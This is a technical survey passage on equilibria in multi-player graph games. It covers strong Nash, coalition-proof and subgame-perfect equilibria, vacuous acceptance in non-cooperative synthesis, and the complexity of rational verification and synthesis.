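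Aumann's 1959 result on acceptable payoffs is the counterpart of the folk theorem for strong Nash equilibrium. Sorin calls the set of these payoffs the β-core of the stage game. The core of Gutierrez and colleagues is slightly more permissive, because a group can object only if it has one joint strategy that works against every reaction, whereas in the β-core it may choose its reply after seeing the outsiders' action.

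The theorem assumes that payoffs are long-run averages, and the players outside a deviating coalition may need to coordinate random choices to punish it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a strong equilibrium exists, since the β-core can be empty. If the players take turns within each round and see all earlier moves, Aumann proves that every payoff of a strong equilibrium can also be achieved with deterministic strategies.

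Repetition also makes it easier to punish groups. If an accomplice reveals itself late, the outsiders can start punishing the larger group in the next round, and the earlier rounds don't affect the averages. By contrast, in the game with vertices a, b and c, it is too late to punish anyone once player 2 has moved the token to c, because players 1 and 2 can then both win whatever anyone else does.

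Rubinstein proves in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames* (1980) that requiring a strong equilibrium after every history doesn't reduce the possible payoffs either, when payoffs are long-run averages and groups can't coordinate random choices. He also gives an example in which the requirement matters under the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals and therefore counts gains that disappear from a long-run average.

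Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, object that Aumann's and Rubinstein's concepts let a deviating group commit to a long-term plan that its members might later abandon. In their alternative, a group can agree only on what to do in the current round, and everyone expects play to continue as prescribed afterwards. The concept requires that no group can gain from such an agreement after any history.

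Their main example has three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and a room for two. Living alone is worth 1 to each. Ann values living with Bella at 3 and with Carol at 2. Bella values living with Carol at 3 and with Ann at 2. Carol values living with Ann at 3 and with Bella at 2. No single arrangement is stable. If Ann and Bella share the room, for instance, Bella and Carol would both gain by sharing it instead.

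But suppose they choose again every month, and everyone expects Ann and Carol to share the room from the next month on if Bella leaves Ann for Carol. Bella then gets 3 for one month and 1 afterwards, compared with 2 every month if she stays. The deviation doesn't pay if

(1−δ)·3 + δ·1 ≤ 2,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Carol would still gain, but she can't deviate without Bella. As with a controller that punishes alone, it is enough to deter one member whom the group needs.

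Ali and Liu find that when players are patient, punishments aimed at individual members can split a group unless its members' interests are fully aligned. Almost every feasible payoff above the minimax levels is then possible. Secret side payments can prevent such splits by aligning the members' interests, which makes the group much harder to punish.

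## Graded payoffs and environments with no equilibrium

A deterrent or a shared interest can keep an environment stable, but some environments have no stable profile. This creates a loophole in non-cooperative synthesis, because a controller that leaves the environment without an equilibrium meets the requirement however badly the system does.

Suppose the system chooses between two branches and loses on both. On the first, player 1 always wins. On the second, players 1 and 2 play the simultaneous heads-or-tails game, which has no Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies because one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. A controller that always takes the second branch passes, although it loses every play.

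Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". Brenguier and colleagues avoid it by requiring at least one equilibrium, as do Kupferman and Shenwald. Other definitions, including the one in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, don't require one. How much this matters depends on whether the chosen kind of equilibrium always exists.

### Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria

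Nash's existence theorem allows players to randomise, but turn-based graph games always have a Nash equilibrium in deterministic strategies, as *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* notes. They also have subgame-perfect equilibria (SPEs) if the players only win or lose, so the parity games of the earlier sections always have an SPE.

When players move simultaneously, there may again be no equilibrium, and whether one exists can depend on how the designer models the game. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) gives two systems that can match each other step for step, which verification tools normally treat as interchangeable, yet only one has a Nash equilibrium. The same problem affects subgame-perfect and strong Nash equilibrium. A routine simplification of the model could therefore remove every equilibrium, so that a controller that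 failed before now passes vacuously.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Strong Nash equilibria (SNEs) can fail to exist even when Nash equilibria do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, for which Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, gives the following numbers. Two suspects can each stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten years. A suspect who serves x years gets a payoff of 11−x:

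| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stays silent** | 10, 10 | 1, 11 |
| **Player 1 confesses** | 11, 1 | 6, 6 |

Each player does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess. But both would do better still if they agreed not to confess, so the game has no strong Nash equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues prove. The result is the same if player 2 sees player 1's choice first, because player 2 would still confess after either choice.

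Repetition does help if the players face this choice forever and care about their average payoff. Both can then stay silent until somebody confesses, and confess forever after that. A lone deviator's average falls to at most 6, and the two can't both average more than 10, so these strategies form an SNE.

Fligler's remedy is a contract that adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses. Confessing then gives a payoff of at most 5, and mutual silence becomes an SNE. In synthesis, a controller with the power to impose such a penalty could do the same, so the designer's choice of controller can create equilibria as well as remove them.

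Mutual confession is a coalition-proof equilibrium, but Liu and colleagues note that such an equilibrium can fail to exist once there are three players. They propose minimising the incentive to deviate instead of requiring it to be zero. They measure each group's incentive as the largest average gain per member it could get by deviating, and look for the joint strategy that makes the largest incentive of any group as small as possible. Players may coordinate their random choices.

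In the game above, the best joint strategy is for both players to stay silent with probability 0.8 and both to confess with probability 0.2. A player who always confesses instead gains 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, or 0.8 on average. If the two agree always to stay silent, each gains 4 in the second case, again 0.8 on average. A higher probability of silence would raise the gain from confessing alone, and a lower one would raise the gain from agreeing on silence. A joint strategy that minimizes the largest average gain from deviating always exists, but even approximating that minimum closely is NP-hard in general.

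### When players only win or lose

The prisoner's dilemma needs graded payoffs because a player who has improved from 6 to 10 can still improve to 11, whereas a player who can only win or lose has nothing more to gain after winning.

If there are two environment players and each can only win or lose, a strong Nash equilibrium (SNE) exists whenever a Nash equilibrium does. If a Nash equilibrium isn't an SNE, both players must lose in it and be able to win by deviating together. After that deviation both players win, so neither can do better, and the new profile is an SNE.

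Three players are enough for a counterexample if they move simultaneously. Each chooses heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 win if all three choices agree, and player 3 wins otherwise.

- If all three agree, player 3 switches and wins.
- If players 1 and 2 disagree with each other, one of them can match the other two and win.
- If players 1 and 2 agree and player 3 differs, nobody can gain alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 can switch together and both win.

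The game has two Nash equilibria and no SNE. Under SNE, every controller that leads to it passes the non-cooperative test vacuously.

There appears to be no published example of a turn-based game with win-or-lose objectives and no SNE. No such game exists with three environment players and parity objectives, at least when the controller has finite memory. Suppose each player follows a fixed winning strategy as soon as it gets the token at a position (including the controller's memory state) from which it can force a win. The restricted game is still turn-based, so it has a Nash equilibrium. This is also an equilibrium of the original game, because the restriction only removes choices from players who would win anyway.

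If this equilibrium isn't an SNE, at least two of the three players can deviate together and win. If the third player also wins, everyone wins and the new profile is an SNE. If the third player loses, it never had the token at a position from which it could force a win, or it would have done so. The new play therefore satisfies the condition for Nash outcomes, and because it has only one loser, it is also the outcome of an SNE.

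This argument fails with four players, because two of them may lose after the deviation and could then deviate together. Whether an SNE always exists in that case appears to be open. *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020), which studies temporal goals on finite plays, builds an automaton to check existence for each game.

### Adding up rewards

Graded payoffs on graphs usually come from rewards. Each edge gives each player a positive or negative number. Write rₖ for the reward that a player receives at step k, starting from k = 0. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, study three ways to evaluate the sequence:

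- **Mean-payoff:** the long-run average of the rewards. If the averages do not settle down, the payoff is the limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which they keep returning.
- **Discounted-sum:** r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, with a discount factor λ between 0 and 1.
- **Energy:** the player starts with 0 and wins if the running total of its rewards never becomes negative. The total can represent fuel or money. This is a win-or-lose objective, although it uses numbers.

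They also consider quantitative reachability, where a player who first reaches its target after k steps gets 1/(k+1), and 0 if it never does.

With a finite-memory controller, Nash equilibria exist for all of these payoffs. SPEs exist for energy because the players only win or lose, and for discounted sums because what happens late in a play hardly affects the payoff. Mean-payoff games are the exception. They may have no SPE, as in an example where players 1 and 2 take turns and each can continue or leave:

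| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 leaves | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody ever leaves | 0 | 3 |

Suppose player 1 plans to leave at infinitely many of its turns. Just before any such turn, player 2 prefers to leave and get 2 rather than 1. Player 1 can therefore always get 2 by waiting instead of leaving as planned, so the plan is not subgame-perfect. Now suppose that from some point on, player 1 never plans to leave. Player 2 then stays to get 3, which gives player 1 only 0. Player 1 would rather leave, so this plan is not subgame-perfect either.

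The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which player 1 leaves at once because player 2 threatens never to leave. If the system has no moves and always gets 0, its only controller fails to guarantee a payoff above 1 under Nash equilibrium. Under SPE, the stricter concept, the controller passes only because the game has no SPE.

### Checking a given controller

Rational verification is the problem of deciding whether, under a given controller, the system gets more than a threshold t in every equilibrium of the environment. Brice and colleagues describe the controller as a finite-state machine, which may leave some choices open, as a protocol does. If it does, the condition must hold for every controller the machine allows.

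Combining the machine with the game graph gives a product game. Each position consists of a vertex and a state of the machine, and only the moves that the machine allows remain. The system no longer makes any decisions, and an extra player makes any choice the machine leaves open. That player's payoff is always 0, so it never has a reason to deviate. The question becomes whether every ordinary equilibrium of the product game gives the system more than t.

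For example, suppose player 1 can wait at a start vertex, where both players earn 0 per step, or move to the system's vertex. There the system can stay, which earns both 1 per step, or go to a dead end worth 0. The machine allows the dead end only if the token has been at the start vertex an even number of times. In the product game, each position also records whether this number is odd or even. Player 1 can leave when the number is odd and get 1, so the system's payoff is 1 in every equilibrium, whichever permitted controller it uses.

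The product game is only polynomially larger than the game and machine together. Conversely, a question about all equilibria of a game becomes a verification problem if we add a system with no moves. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial time. Brice and colleagues obtain these results for verification:

| Payoffs | Nash | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
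| Quantitative reachability | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean-payoff | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Discounted-sum | at least as hard as an open problem | at least as hard as the same problem |
| Energy | undecidable | undecidable, even with two environment players |

The coNP results mean that any bad equilibrium has a short description that an algorithm can check. For parity objectives, verification is therefore easier than non-cooperative synthesis, which is PSPACE-hard.

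The open problem for discounted sums is to decide whether some infinite sequence of two given numbers a and b has a discounted sum of exactly t. In the reduction, two players receive opposite rewards. One would leave if the sum were below t and the other if it were above t, so both stay in equilibrium only if it is exactly t. Brice describes its decidability as a long-standing open question. An algorithm can at least confirm that a controller is correct, but it may run forever if the controller isn't.

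The proof for energy uses a machine with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine halts. A play simulates a run of the machine, and the players' energy levels store the counters. Each counter has two players. If the play treats a positive counter as zero, one of them gains by going to an exit. If it treats a zero counter as positive, the other runs out of energy and would have done better to stop earlier. Equilibria can therefore simulate only correct runs, and a further player wins in every equilibrium exactly when the machine never halts.

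### As rational as possible

Brice and colleagues propose "achaotic" verification to close the loophole for SPE in mean-payoff games. In an ε-SPE, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. If there is no exact SPE, they take the smallest ε for which an ε-SPE exists and require the system to exceed its threshold in every ε-SPE for that ε.

In the game where players 1 and 2 can leave, the smallest ε is 1. If both plan to leave at every turn, player 1 could gain 1 by waiting for player 2 to leave, and nobody could gain more. The table below compares three definitions in this game. The system has no moves, always gets the same payoff and needs a payoff above 1.

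| Definition, under SPE | System always gets 0 | System always gets 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System succeeds in every equilibrium | accepts | accepts |
| Same, and at least one equilibrium exists | rejects | rejects |
| Achaotic | rejects | accepts |

Requiring an equilibrium to exist prevents the absurd acceptance in the first column, but it also rejects a system that succeeds whatever the players do. The achaotic definition avoids both errors.

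The achaotic definition agrees with the usual one whenever an exact equilibrium exists, since the smallest ε is then 0. Among the payoffs here, the two differ only for SPE in mean-payoff games, where the achaotic problem is harder. An algorithm can find the smallest ε by binary search, using an NP oracle to check whether an ε-SPE exists, and then query the oracle once more to check whether any ε-SPE for that smallest ε is bad for the system. Brice and colleagues prove that the problem is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle.

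When a machine allows several controllers, the 2023 definition uses one ε for all of them, so a controller that needs a larger ε than the others can still pass vacuously. Brice's thesis chooses ε separately for each controller. Both versions use the same ε for every player, so the result can change if we measure one player's payoffs in cents instead of euros.

### Finding a controller

Synthesis has to consider all controllers, including those with infinite memory, which can leave a mean-payoff game without even a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can wait at a vertex where it earns nothing. If it leaves after k steps, the controller repeats a cycle forever in which player 1 earns 1 for k steps and then 0 for one step. Player 1's average is k/(k+1), so waiting one step longer is always better, but waiting forever gives 0. Player 1 therefore has no best choice, so there is no equilibrium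 to check and the controller passes whatever payoff the system gets.

This example is based on one that Brice presents for discounted sums, but it can't work for such payoffs. The longer player 1 waits, the closer its discounted payoff comes to the payoff for waiting forever, so if no finite waiting time is best, waiting forever is best.

Brice leaves open whether non-cooperative synthesis is decidable in mean-payoff games, for both Nash equilibrium and SPE, and under both the usual and the achaotic definition. The problem is also open when the controller must have finite memory, although an algorithm can then list all finite-memory controllers and verify each under the usual definition. This procedure eventually finds a correct controller if one exists, but otherwise never stops. Brice considers it a reasonable conjecture that finite memory is enough for the system under the achaotic definition.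 The waiting example shows that it is not enough under the usual definition.

Synthesis for energy games is undecidable because verification is undecidable. A system with no moves has only one controller, so finding a correct controller is the same as verifying that one.

### Preferences that compare plays

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* replaces each player's payoffs with an automaton that reads two plays in parallel and determines whether the player prefers the second. These automata can express all the win-or-lose objectives in the earlier sections and some graded payoffs. They also allow preferences that are cyclic or leave two plays incomparable, which can arise when a player weighs cost, performance and reliability against each other.

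Such games may have no Nash equilibrium, sometimes for a trivial reason. If a designer writes "at least as good" but means "better", the player prefers every play to itself. Then no profile is an equilibrium, and every controller passes the non-cooperative test.

Cooperative synthesis under Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete in this setting, because an automaton of polynomial size can recognise the equilibrium outcomes. Non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable, even with one environment player.

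The proof uses a version of Post's correspondence problem. Each letter of an alphabet has a left and a right translation, both words in a second alphabet. The problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of letters has equal left and right translations, and no algorithm can do this for all inputs.

In the game, the controller spells out a sequence of letters. After each letter, player 1 can let it continue or demand the left or right translation from that letter on. Player 1's preferences form a chain:

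1. Demanding the left translation at the first letter is better than never interrupting.
2. Demanding the right translation at the first letter is better still, if the two translations are equal.
3. On the right, it is always better to interrupt one letter later, if the two texts fit together.
4. On the left, it is always better to interrupt one letter earlier, under the same condition.

If the controller spells out a solution to the correspondence problem and translates it correctly, player 1 can improve on every play, so there is no equilibrium. If any of the texts fail to match, there is a play that player 1 cannot improve on, and it is an equilibrium outcome. No play satisfies the system's own preference, so a controller can succeed only by leaving no equilibrium. Such a controller exists exactly when the correspondence problem has a solution.

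The problem remains undecidable even if we require an equilibrium to exist, although this proof relies on vacuous acceptance. To show this, we let player 1 first choose between this game and an exit where the system is satisfied, and we make the exit incomparable with every other play. Taking the exit is then always an equilibrium, and a controller passes exactly when there is no other equilibrium.

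The problem is difficult because player 1 compares plays on different branches, so whether one branch is stable depends on what the controller would do on another. For a given finite-memory controller, the product construction still works, and verification is PSPACE-complete in both the cooperative and non-cooperative cases.
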